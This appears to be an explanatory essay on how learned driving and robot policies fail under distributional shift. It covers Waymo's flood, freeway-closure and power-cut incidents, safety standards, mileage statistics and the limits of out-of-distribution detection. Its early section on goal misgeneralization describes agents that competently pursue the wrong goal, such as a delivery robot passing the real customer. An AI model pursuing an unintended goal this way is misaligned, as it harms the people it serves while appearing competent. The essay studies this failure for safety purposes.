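Underspecification differs from bias in the training data, which would cause much the same errors in every model. D'Amour's team mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model trained on those images would tend to use the ink, because it helped predict the diagnosis. With the pixelated images, the training data gave no basis for preferring one classifier's behaviour over another's, so the result depended partly on the random seed, which nobody had chosen for its effect on safety. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each behaviour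 that matters in use, which requires someone to think of the behaviour first.

### Learning the wrong goal

A policy may also keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward for reaching the customer, and during training the customer always waits at the last house in the street, so going to the last house always earns the full reward. If a customer then waits at the third house, the robot may still avoid every obstacle but pass her and continue to the last house.

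*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, from a failure of capability, in which the agent becomes incompetent. In the paper's experiments, agents trained on a wide variety of computer-generated game levels still went wrong when the researchers slightly modified the games. More diverse training could help agents tell the real reward from things that merely accompanied it.

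A more skilled system does not necessarily behave better under distributional shift. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a model of how the world works. Improving the model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the policy's measure of success is biased, better planning makes it reach the wrong result more efficiently. For example, a delivery robot heading for the wrong house would get there sooner if it navigated better.

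*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces part of the problem to training for the best average score. If the customer waits at the last house in 999 streets out of 1,000, a robot that always goes to the last house loses almost nothing on average. The alternative is to concentrate training on the streets with the greatest regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the policy's own. In small simulated worlds, current methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training on randomly varied levels, though they did not always find the policy the theory recommends.

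### Driving models on altered roads

These mechanisms explain how a policy could fail under shift, but not how much shift affects current systems. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured the effect on seven learned driving models in the CARLA simulator, using 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in each pair had the same location and traffic, but one had an ordinary CARLA scene and the other had a change that the models had not seen in training, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Any difference in performance between the two was therefore likely to come from the change.

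The models' success rate was on average 22.8 per cent lower than on the familiar routes. The table shows results for the four models that did best on those routes and for a rule-based program.

| System | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based program | 97.0% | 95.3% |

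The rule-based program is not a fair comparison because it received information directly from the simulator and the researchers had extended it to handle the new scenes. Its results show that the altered routes were passable, but not that written rules cope better with unexpected conditions.

The size of the drop depended on what the car had to do. On a combined score for driving quality and success, the four models lost only 7.2 per cent when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. They lost 53.6 per cent when they had to do something rare in training, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road. In one test a wall stood across the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road on it. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0, including that of TransFuser++, whose lidar does not depend on what is printed on a wall.

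Poor perception cannot explain all of this. PlanT 2.0 receives exact object positions from the simulator, yet it had the largest relative fall in success of the seven. On routes with roadworks, its score dropped from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to the cones rather than the blocked lane. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that simulator results may not carry over to real roads, but they regard robustness in simulation as a minimum requirement.

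A change of city is a more ordinary kind of shift. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a test of SparseDrive, a model trained only on data from Boston. Its collision rate was 0.01 per cent in Boston and between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent in three districts of Singapore. Its average path error rose from 0.61 metres to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres.

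Wang and colleagues also ran their experiment in the other direction, from Boston to Singapore. A policy that had imitated human drivers in Boston reached its destination in 42 per cent of simulated nine-second scenes in Singapore, compared with 55 per cent for a policy trained in the same way on Singapore data. Much of the failure came from imitating a fairly small set of 3,200 scenes, rather than from the change of city.

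The team then let copies of the Boston policy drive together on Singapore's maps. Training rewarded the policy for reaching destinations, penalised it for crashing or leaving the road, and kept it close to the original human style. Success rose to between 87 and 94 per cent without any recordings of Singapore drivers. The same kind of practice on Boston's roads helped much less. The simulation left out perception, and the method works only if engineers know which city to prepare for.

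### Robots with broader training

Engineers who do not know where a machine will end up can train it on a wider range of situations. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) tested whether this helps robot arms. The researchers trained some policies from scratch on a single task, and others first on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks and then on the single task. They ran each policy 200 times per task in most of the simulated tests. In the trials with real robots, the evaluators did not know which policy they were watching.

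Under normal conditions, the broadly trained policies were clearly better on 3 of 16 simulated tasks. After the researchers altered the conditions, these policies were clearly better on 10. Broad training therefore helped more under shift, although performance still fell on most tasks.

*π0.5* (2025) describes a similar result for household robots. The researchers trained versions of a model on data from between 3 and 104 locations, then tested them on chores such as putting dishes in a sink, in mock homes that were not in the training data. Performance generally improved with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes, but only when the models had also trained on a broad mixture of other data, much of it from different robots. Some of these comparisons used just ten trials per task. By September 2026 a newer model had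 outperformed π0.5. *WLA³* (2026) reports an average success rate of 81.9 per cent on six real-robot tasks with unfamiliar object positions, lighting and backgrounds, 15.7 percentage points higher than π0.5.

Broad training seems to help mainly with the kinds of variation it contains. SimLingo builds on a model trained on images and language, but its performance fell more on the altered routes than that of most of the other driving models. In the household experiments, removing the data from other robots clearly hurt performance on the chores, while removing images and text from the web made no statistically significant difference. The web data did matter when the robot had to pick out kinds of objects missing from its robot training.

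Tests that vary one thing at a time support this. The success rate of the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell by less than 2 percentage points when researchers changed the lighting or background or added sensor noise, but by 78.8 points, to 9.8 per cent, when they moved the camera. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested nine robot models on unchanged tasks, varying only the hardware and its set-up, such as camera mounting, table height or the strength of the motors' response. Success fell from 93.2 per cent to 76.7 per cent with moderate changes and 50.9 per cent with the most severe. Training on altered images did not help with faults that left the camera's view unchanged.

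## What engineers count as an anticipated environment

No training covers every condition, so the builders of a robotaxi must decide which conditions the car should handle and which it should avoid. They record this decision as the car's operational design domain. J3016, a standard on levels of driving automation from the engineering society SAE International, limits the term to conditions in which the designers specifically meant the system to work.

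ISO 34503, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives developers a shared vocabulary for describing a domain. It groups conditions into scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and darkness), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). An earlier British specification, PAS 1883, lists flooded roads and roadworks, so a developer who works through it has to decide what to do about both.

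Regulators also rely on the domain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expanded domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. Federal crash reports have a field headed "Within ODD", and Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) lists "Yes" for a freeway collision involving a driverless Waymo. That entry shows only that the car was in conditions where Waymo intended it to drive, not that Waymo had designed it for whatever happened there.

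A condition outside the domain may still have been anticipated, since engineers often exclude conditions because they have thought about them. Engineers may have foreseen fog, for example, and given the car a response that works, such as driving more slowly. They may have foreseen it and excluded it, so that the cars stay in the depot on foggy days. They may have foreseen it but handled it wrongly, so that the car slows down too little. Or they may never have thought of it.

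Which of these fits an accident depends on how specifically one describes the condition. Waymo had foreseen floods in general, but perhaps not deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. A detailed enough description makes every accident unforeseen, because no two are identical, while one as vague as "something is in the way" makes every accident foreseen. A sensible description covers only cases that call for the same response. If stopping for deep water is safe on a quiet street but risks a rear-end collision on a fast road, engineers need to consider the two separately.

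### Known and unknown hazards

A car can be dangerous when none of its parts has failed. For example, a working camera may be unable to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. The British standards body BSI distinguishes ISO 21448, which covers such problems, from the ISO 26262 series, which covers system failures. Under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the hazard may come from inadequate specification, such as when nobody specified what the car should do at a closed slip road, or from inadequate performance, such as when the car is meant to turn away but cannot read the sign.

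The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas. The examples here are illustrative:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car meets a red light and stops | Area 2: engineers know that low sun can hide a pedestrian from the camera |
| Unknown | Area 4: the car passes a kind of parade float that nobody considered, without trouble | Area 3: a pattern of cones that nobody tested leads the car into a closed lane |

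Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They can deal with a scenario in Area 2 by redesigning the car or by keeping it away from the condition. They first have to discover a scenario in Area 3, through road driving, simulation or analysis. ISO's draft of the standard has a separate chapter on evaluating Area 3.

A familiar condition can contain unknown scenarios. Developers know that freeways have roadworks, but no one may have tested a wide gap between two cones with a slow lorry in the next lane. A condition that engineers foresaw but handled wrongly can therefore belong to Area 2 or Area 3, depending on whether they knew that the car's response would fail.

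Engineers also have to anticipate how people will misuse the system. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the predecessor of the current standard, covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" that could lead directly to hazardous behaviour. A passenger opening a door in moving traffic would be an example. Deliberately altering how the system operates counts as "feature abuse", which the document excludes. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which seems to be feature abuse. Companies now have good reason to expect this, so a hazard can be foreseeable in the ordinary sense even if a safety standard doesn't cover it.

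### The safety case

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires a developer to combine all this in a safety case. Koopman, the standard's primary author (Koopman, 2023), defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that safety engineering has made a system meet a comprehensive set of safety constraints (Koopman, 2024).

The flood section of a safety case might start with the claim that the cars do not drive into water they cannot cross. The argument could be that weather controls keep the cars away from most floods, sensors detect the rest, and a car stops when it detects deep water. Each step would need its own evidence, such as records of past storms for the weather controls and track tests for the stopping. The event in San Antonio would have refuted the last step for faster roads, and a reviewer could have asked beforehand whether the track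 tests covered such roads.

UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or justify leaving it out. It sets no pass mark and no minimum number of test miles. The lists draw on other engineers' experience, so they cannot include a hazard that nobody has encountered. The standard therefore also requires developers to keep monitoring a system in use and to revise the safety case when events contradict it.

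### How many miles would be enough

A developer might hope to replace much of this argument with a long record of safe driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how long the record would have to be.

Let F be the probability of a death in each mile driven. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then

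(1 − F)ⁿ

Suppose the developer wants 95 per cent confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. It needs n to be so large that cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / F

Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is below the American human-driver rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12 and a half years to do this. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take some 400 years.

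The time needed is a weaker objection than it was in 2016, since Waymo's cars have now driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. A more lasting difficulty, raised by a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, is that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo updates its software and opens services in new cities. Most of the software carries over between releases, so restarting the mileage count with each one would be too strict. But the release that caused the school-bus recall shows that an update can introduce a fault the earlier miles could not have revealed.

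The calculation also treats each mile as an independent trial. Cars that share a policy can all make the same mistake at the same place, so a fleet's incidents may come in clusters. Driving a million miles on roads without closures reveals little about how the fleet will behave the first night a busy freeway is closed.

### Why rare hazards add up

A record of safe miles does not show how many kinds of hazard remain undiscovered. Suppose there are 1,000 types of hazard that the engineers have not considered, and a car meets each type once in 10 million miles on average. The combined rate is

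1,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/10,000

so the car meets a surprise about every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year could expect to wait a thousand years for any particular type, but would meet one of the thousand types about once a year. A fleet covering a million miles a day would have about 100 surprises daily.

Testing would help in this example. The chance that a given type has not appeared after M miles is e^(−M/10,000,000). After 10 million miles, about 368 types would remain unseen, and one of them would occur about every 27,000 miles, even if the engineers had fixed every other type. After 50 million miles, only about seven types would remain unseen, and one of them would occur about every 1.5 million miles.

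Testing removes much less risk when the same total risk is spread over more hazards, each of them rarer. Koopman (2018) compares two cars that both start with one unsafe surprise per million miles. The first faces 100 types of surprise, each arising once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal each type about ten times, and with luck the engineers would fix them all. The second faces 100,000 types, each arising once in 100 billion miles. The same testing would reveal only about 1 per cent of them, and fixing those would lengthen the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

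In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that if real surprises follow a pattern like the second car's, developers may never reach acceptable safety just by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. The cars would also need to cope with new situations. Whether real roads follow this pattern is an empirical question, and Koopman's slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

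Engineers can get some evidence on this from their own records. Both of Koopman's cars would have about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, but the first car's would keep repeating, while nearly all of the second car's would be different. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance that the next event is of a new type roughly equals the share of past events whose type has appeared only once. That share is close to zero for the first car and about 99 per cent for the second. Engineers can use the estimate to judge how much they have yet to discover, but not what it is. The estimate also depends on what they count as the same type. If they file every roadworks incident under one heading, they will seem to have run out of surprises sooner than if they separate closed ramps from gaps between cones.

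### Deep water on a fast road

Waymo's 2026 recalls give some indication of which conditions cause trouble in practice. In its flood recall, filed with NHTSA, the company described a defect specific to higher-speed roads, where a car that detected possibly impassable water might "slow but not stop". The wording suggests that the cars did stop on slower roads. Waymo had evidently foreseen deep water, because the software could recognise it and had a response to it, but that response was wrong for higher-speed roads.

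One can only guess why speed made a difference. Stopping in a 40 mph lane exposes a car to traffic from behind, so engineers may have weighed that danger against another and misjudged them. They may also have designed the response for slow streets without considering fast ones, in which case they foresaw the general condition but not its combination with high speed.

Waymo's exclusions also failed to keep a car in San Antonio off the road, because they did not cover the conditions there. After the event, the company excluded "additional" operating conditions with a raised risk of floods on faster roads, which implies that it had already excluded some.

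### Closed freeways

Waymo's trouble with freeway closures lasted much longer. On 11 April one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The road authorities had planned these works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, recalled in The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near a merge. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. By then thirteen cars had entered construction zones, but on only three dates. One would expect such clustering from cars that share a driving policy.

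Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June and began updating the cars on 16 June. In its first report to NHTSA, filed on 17 June, it could only outline the remedy. The amended report of 2 July gives the details. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more weight against other freeway hazards. It also slowed a car down when it detected that the car might already be in one. Waymo found better ways to identify planned works and made more remote assistance available to cars that still entered a zone. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all 3,871 affected vehicles had the update by 29 June.

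The incursions resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

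Eleven incidents in 40 days show that the June fix was not enough, though it may still have reduced the failure rate. Nobody outside the company can compare the rates before and after without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. The fix may have worked on closures like those in Phoenix and the Bay Area and failed on others. Waymo attributed the autumn incidents to unusual circumstances, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The fleet met these circumstances about twice a week, although they may have been rare for any one car.

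Waymo had foreseen by October, at the latest, that its cars might enter closed lanes, since it had by then written a recall report about the problem and designed a remedy. Both the spring and autumn incidents therefore count as cases where engineers foresaw the conditions but handled them wrongly. The report's two suggested causes fairly closely match the two weaknesses that ISO 21448 describes. Failing to recognise a zone is inadequate performance, and giving other hazards too much priority looks more like an inadequate specification, although a learned policy may have acquired those priorities from data.

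Without waiting for another update, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes the two incidents behind the decision. In one, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions.

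Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers reports that each appears to cover the entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. When Waymo announced the recalls, it was still working on a permanent remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

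### Police officers in the road

The incident on Highway 280 involved a traffic break, which Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. A patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which gives crews a gap in traffic to clear debris or deal with a crash. The first one Hogan met confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the officer. The Waymo on Highway 280 tried to get past, moving briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

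Waymo's engineers could easily have known about traffic breaks, whether or not they had designed a response. The highway patrol uses the manoeuvre routinely, and Waymo had tested on California highways for years before it offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A traffic break is still the best candidate among these cases for a condition the engineers never foresaw, because no sign or lane marking marks it and a driver has to infer the rule from the officer's actions.

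The second November recall followed a collision at a junction. According to Claims Journal, the car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software to address this on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The company had clearly foreseen hand signals, and the car could obey them. A human driver who has been told to wait would normally keep waiting if a lorry passed in front of the officer, but a car that responds only to signals it can currently see would stop following the instruction. Engineers would not find this failure if they tested hand signals only with the officer in full view.

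Most of Waymo's recalls in 2026 thus concerned ordinary conditions that the company had foreseen, at least in general terms. Tech Brew (2026) similarly says of robotaxi failures in general that many occur in relatively common situations and so do not count as edge cases. This weakens the defence that the real world is too varied for anyone to anticipate. It does not refute Koopman's arithmetic, because a common condition such as roadworks may have many rare variants.

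Recalls may also understate how common unforeseen hazards are. A company or regulator is more likely to identify a defect when several cars fail in the same recognisable way than when one car meets something bizarre and nothing similar happens again.

### Narrowing the domain

Waymo responded to both the flood and the freeway incidents by restricting where and when its cars could drive. Such restrictions can take effect faster than a software fix. The company applied the flood restrictions to every affected car on the day of the event, whereas the software update for freeways took from mid-May to late June. Engineers can also exclude a condition before they understand why the cars mishandle it.

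How well an exclusion works depends on who or what has to detect the boundary. Freeways are on the map, so Waymo can keep its cars off them without relying on sensors. Floods are harder to exclude because the company must predict them from weather reports and its knowledge of the roads, and the car stranded in Atlanta in May showed that it will miss some. Unplanned lane closures are harder still, because a crew may put out cones minutes before a car arrives, and the car may be the first part of the system able to detect them.

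Prediction alone is not enough to keep cars out of deep water. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a day and would meet impassable water once every 100,000 miles, or ten times a day. If weather controls prevent nine out of ten encounters, one a day remains. If the cars recognise the water and stop in 95 per cent of the remaining encounters, a car will still drive into deep water about every 20 days.

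Critics can therefore object that a restricted domain protects people only if the car detects when it has left the domain. For some conditions this objection is close to decisive. Waymo could declare that its domain excludes closed lanes, but a car that mistook a closed lane for an open one would still classify itself as inside the domain. The declaration would change the paperwork, and perhaps the answer in a crash report, but not the car's behaviour. The June software partly addressed the problem by making cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, but that safeguard also depended on recognising the zone.

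A company can avoid the difficulty by excluding a much broader set of roads. Keeping cars off all freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, even if their sensors miss the closure. But it also rules out trips on open freeways and sends the cars onto local roads with more junctions and pedestrians, so overall safety could improve or worsen.

Remote staff can also catch a car that has strayed. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, regards remote assistance as an "unlikely hero", but wants the industry to look seriously at how effective it is. Staff can help if the car detects that it can't interpret a closure, but a car that doesn't detect the problem may drive into a closed lane without ever requesting help. Even a boundary that is clear on the map can cause problems. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if police divert it onto a highway where it is not allowed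 to drive.

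## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and stopping safely

A car can signal for help only if its software detects that help is needed. Engineers cannot list every situation the car will encounter, but they can add a detector that raises an alarm when an observation differs too much from the training data. Researchers call such an observation an out-of-distribution input.

An unfamiliar input may still fall within the operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. Chinese signs are outside its domain, but a rare European sign is inside it and may still be unfamiliar if few training images showed one. A familiar input can also fall outside the domain. If a company stopped using freeways after its cars had driven on them for years, freeways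 would be outside the domain, but a novelty detector trained on the old data would be unlikely to flag them.

### How detectors work

Most detectors turn an observation into a single number and raise an alarm if it crosses a threshold. The simplest ones use the model's own confidence. An image classifier gives each category k that it knows a score z_k, then converts the scores into probabilities:

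p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

The detector raises an alarm if the classifier's largest probability is low. This takes almost no computation, but the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent across the known categories, which leaves nothing for "none of these". Suppose a classifier has only two categories, car and truck, and gives a dog a raw score of 4 for truck and 0 for car. These scores convert to a 98 per cent probability of truck, so the detector raises no alarm.

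In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how often such methods fail. They tested 14 image models, with thresholds that let 95 per cent of familiar images pass without an alarm. On average, the confidence-based methods also let more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar images pass. These methods raise false alarms too. A familiar photograph that contains several objects can produce low confidence because more than one answer is right.

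Other detectors measure distance from the training data. The classifier converts each image into a list of numbers called features. The detector stores the average features of each known category and calculates how far a new image lies from the nearest average, relative to the usual spread. If a feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image with a value of 16 lies three standard deviations away. The method fails when the classifier has not learned the features that distinguish new images from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. A dog got a higher novelty score than a familiar image only about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

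Engineers can also detect unfamiliar inputs by training several models on the same data from different random starting values and measuring how much their answers to the same input differ. The eye-disease models that D'Amour's team studied show why this can work, since they agreed on images from familiar cameras but diverged on images from a new type of camera. However, models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. More training data can even make the detector worse, because the models' answers converge even on objects that are still unfamiliar.

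Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee to any of these novelty scores. Engineers first calculate the scores of n familiar scenes that they kept out of training. For a new scene, the method produces

p = (1 + number of the n scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 9 of 999 stored familiar scenes score at least as high as the new one, p is 1 per cent. A detector that raises an alarm whenever p is 5 per cent or less will give false alarms on at most 5 per cent of familiar scenes on average. This holds only if those scenes come from the same distribution as the stored ones, so a change of season can break the guarantee. The guarantee also does not limit how many unfamiliar scenes the detector will miss, and it would hold even if the novelty scores were random numbers.

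### Why no detector covers every kind of novelty

Better engineering cannot remove all of these failures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that detection is impossible to learn in several broad settings. Learning here means that, as the number of familiar training examples grows, the detector's expected performance approaches the best that any detector of its type could achieve, whatever kind of novelty it then meets.

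One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar situations can look the same to a sensor. Brown water, for example, may look the same to a camera whether it is ten centimetres or a metre deep. If the training data contain only shallow water, a detector has to flag both depths as unfamiliar or flag neither. Which is better depends on how often the car will encounter deep water, and the training data contain no information about that.

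Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they do not overlap with familiar ones. Suppose the training data include white, red and blue lorries but no yellow ones. A yellow vehicle could be an ordinary lorry in a colour missing from the data, or a new kind of machine that moves differently. Both possibilities fit the same training data, but the system should treat the first as familiar and the second as unfamiliar, so any fixed rule gets one of them wrong.

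Detectors can still be useful despite this result. In a longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show that detection can be learned under certain conditions, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that different situations need different detectors.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, but prove that it is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its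 false alarms become rarer as the training data grow. Traffic may not offer such a gap, because a closed lane can differ from an open one by only a few cones.

A designer therefore has to assume something about what unfamiliar inputs will look like. One approach is to include examples of "anything else" in training. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. The model correctly treated bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the categories it knew.

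### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a detector on examples they made by artificially raising patches of road in lidar scans. They tested it on recordings of real roads containing objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. The detector scored an unfamiliar lidar point higher than a familiar one 99 per cent of the time. Its average precision, a measure that falls when many alarms are false, was 61 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a method that relies on disagreement among a group of models.

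The detector did much worse at picking out whole objects, finding only about 26 per cent of them. An older confidence-based method found about as many, but with far more false alarms.

Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues found that, even with a very large model trained on internet-scale data, no detector using the model's features could bring the error on a difficult test down to 5 per cent. Training a model to be unsure about unfamiliar things can also make it worse at coping with them. In one of their experiments, such training lowered accuracy on altered images by more than 10 per cent. A car should usually keep driving competently in light rain, so designers have to decide which changes should trigger an alarm.

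Developers often include language in driving models specifically to deal with rare situations, but they have been slow to test whether the models can recognise unfamiliar ones. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of driving models that use language, reports that methods for detecting distributional shift during a drive exist but are "entirely absent from current evaluations".

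### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes but also flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. In 10,000 scenes, it would raise about 500 false alarms and about one correct one. The lidar detector performed similarly on single points, flagging 3.3 per cent of the familiar points when set to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

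In a million scenes, 100 are unfamiliar and cause 95 alarms. The other 999,900 cause 49,995. The probability that an alarm is real is

95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.0019

or about 1 in 530. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent.

A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If both perform equally well and the car responds only when both raise an alarm, about 1 in 29 of these joint alarms is real, and the pair misses nearly 10 per cent of unfamiliar scenes. But two detectors trained on the same data will probably share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

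Given these numbers, stopping at every alarm from the single detector makes sense only if carrying on through an unfamiliar scene causes, on average, more than about 526 times as much harm as a needless stop. Slowing down slightly does less harm than stopping does when the alarm is false, so a designer could have the car slow down for ordinary alarms and stop only on stronger evidence.

The proportion of alarms that are real can also change suddenly. If a disaster made 1 scene in 10 unfamiliar, about 68 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real. Every car in the area would also raise an alarm on 14 per cent of scenes instead of 5 per cent, so a company that relied on people to answer the alarms would need far more people at short notice.

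### Stopping, pulling over and asking a person

Engineers call the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip a minimal risk condition. The name is misleading. As Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out, the SAE definition only requires a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. Each fallback depends on something that may also have failed:

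| Fallback | What it needs | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Working brakes | Traffic hits the car from behind, or the car blocks an ambulance |
| Pull over | Enough perception and control to keep driving | The car moves when it should stay still |
| Ask remote staff | A network connection, a free worker and time to wait | The answer comes late or is wrong |
| Ask a person in the car | Someone who is alert and able to take over | The person reacts too late |

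Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, based a car's response to a fault on which functions still worked. According to an engineering analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, a car with a minor fault could finish its shift, while one with a more serious fault pulled over. A car that had lost its main driving functions stopped quickly in its lane. This approach is sensible if the car diagnoses its own condition correctly.

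### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that, according to Waymo's data, its robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA's) account of a public hearing, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

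Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights and designed its cars to treat them as four-way stops, though the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a Waymo statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But they sent so many requests at once that it caused a backlog, and some cars had to wait.

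Suppose 20 workers each answer one confirmation request a minute from autonomous cars. If 5 requests arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If a power cut raises that to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take 10 minutes to reach the front. Asking for confirmation may be the safest choice for each car, but it can still cause a traffic jam when hundreds of cars do it.

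More staff would have solved only part of the problem. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot contact staff for help. Bryant Walker Smith noted in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately.

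Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and that it did not look like a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He seems right about the immediate cause, but the designers had also made the cars depend on a limited supply of human answers.

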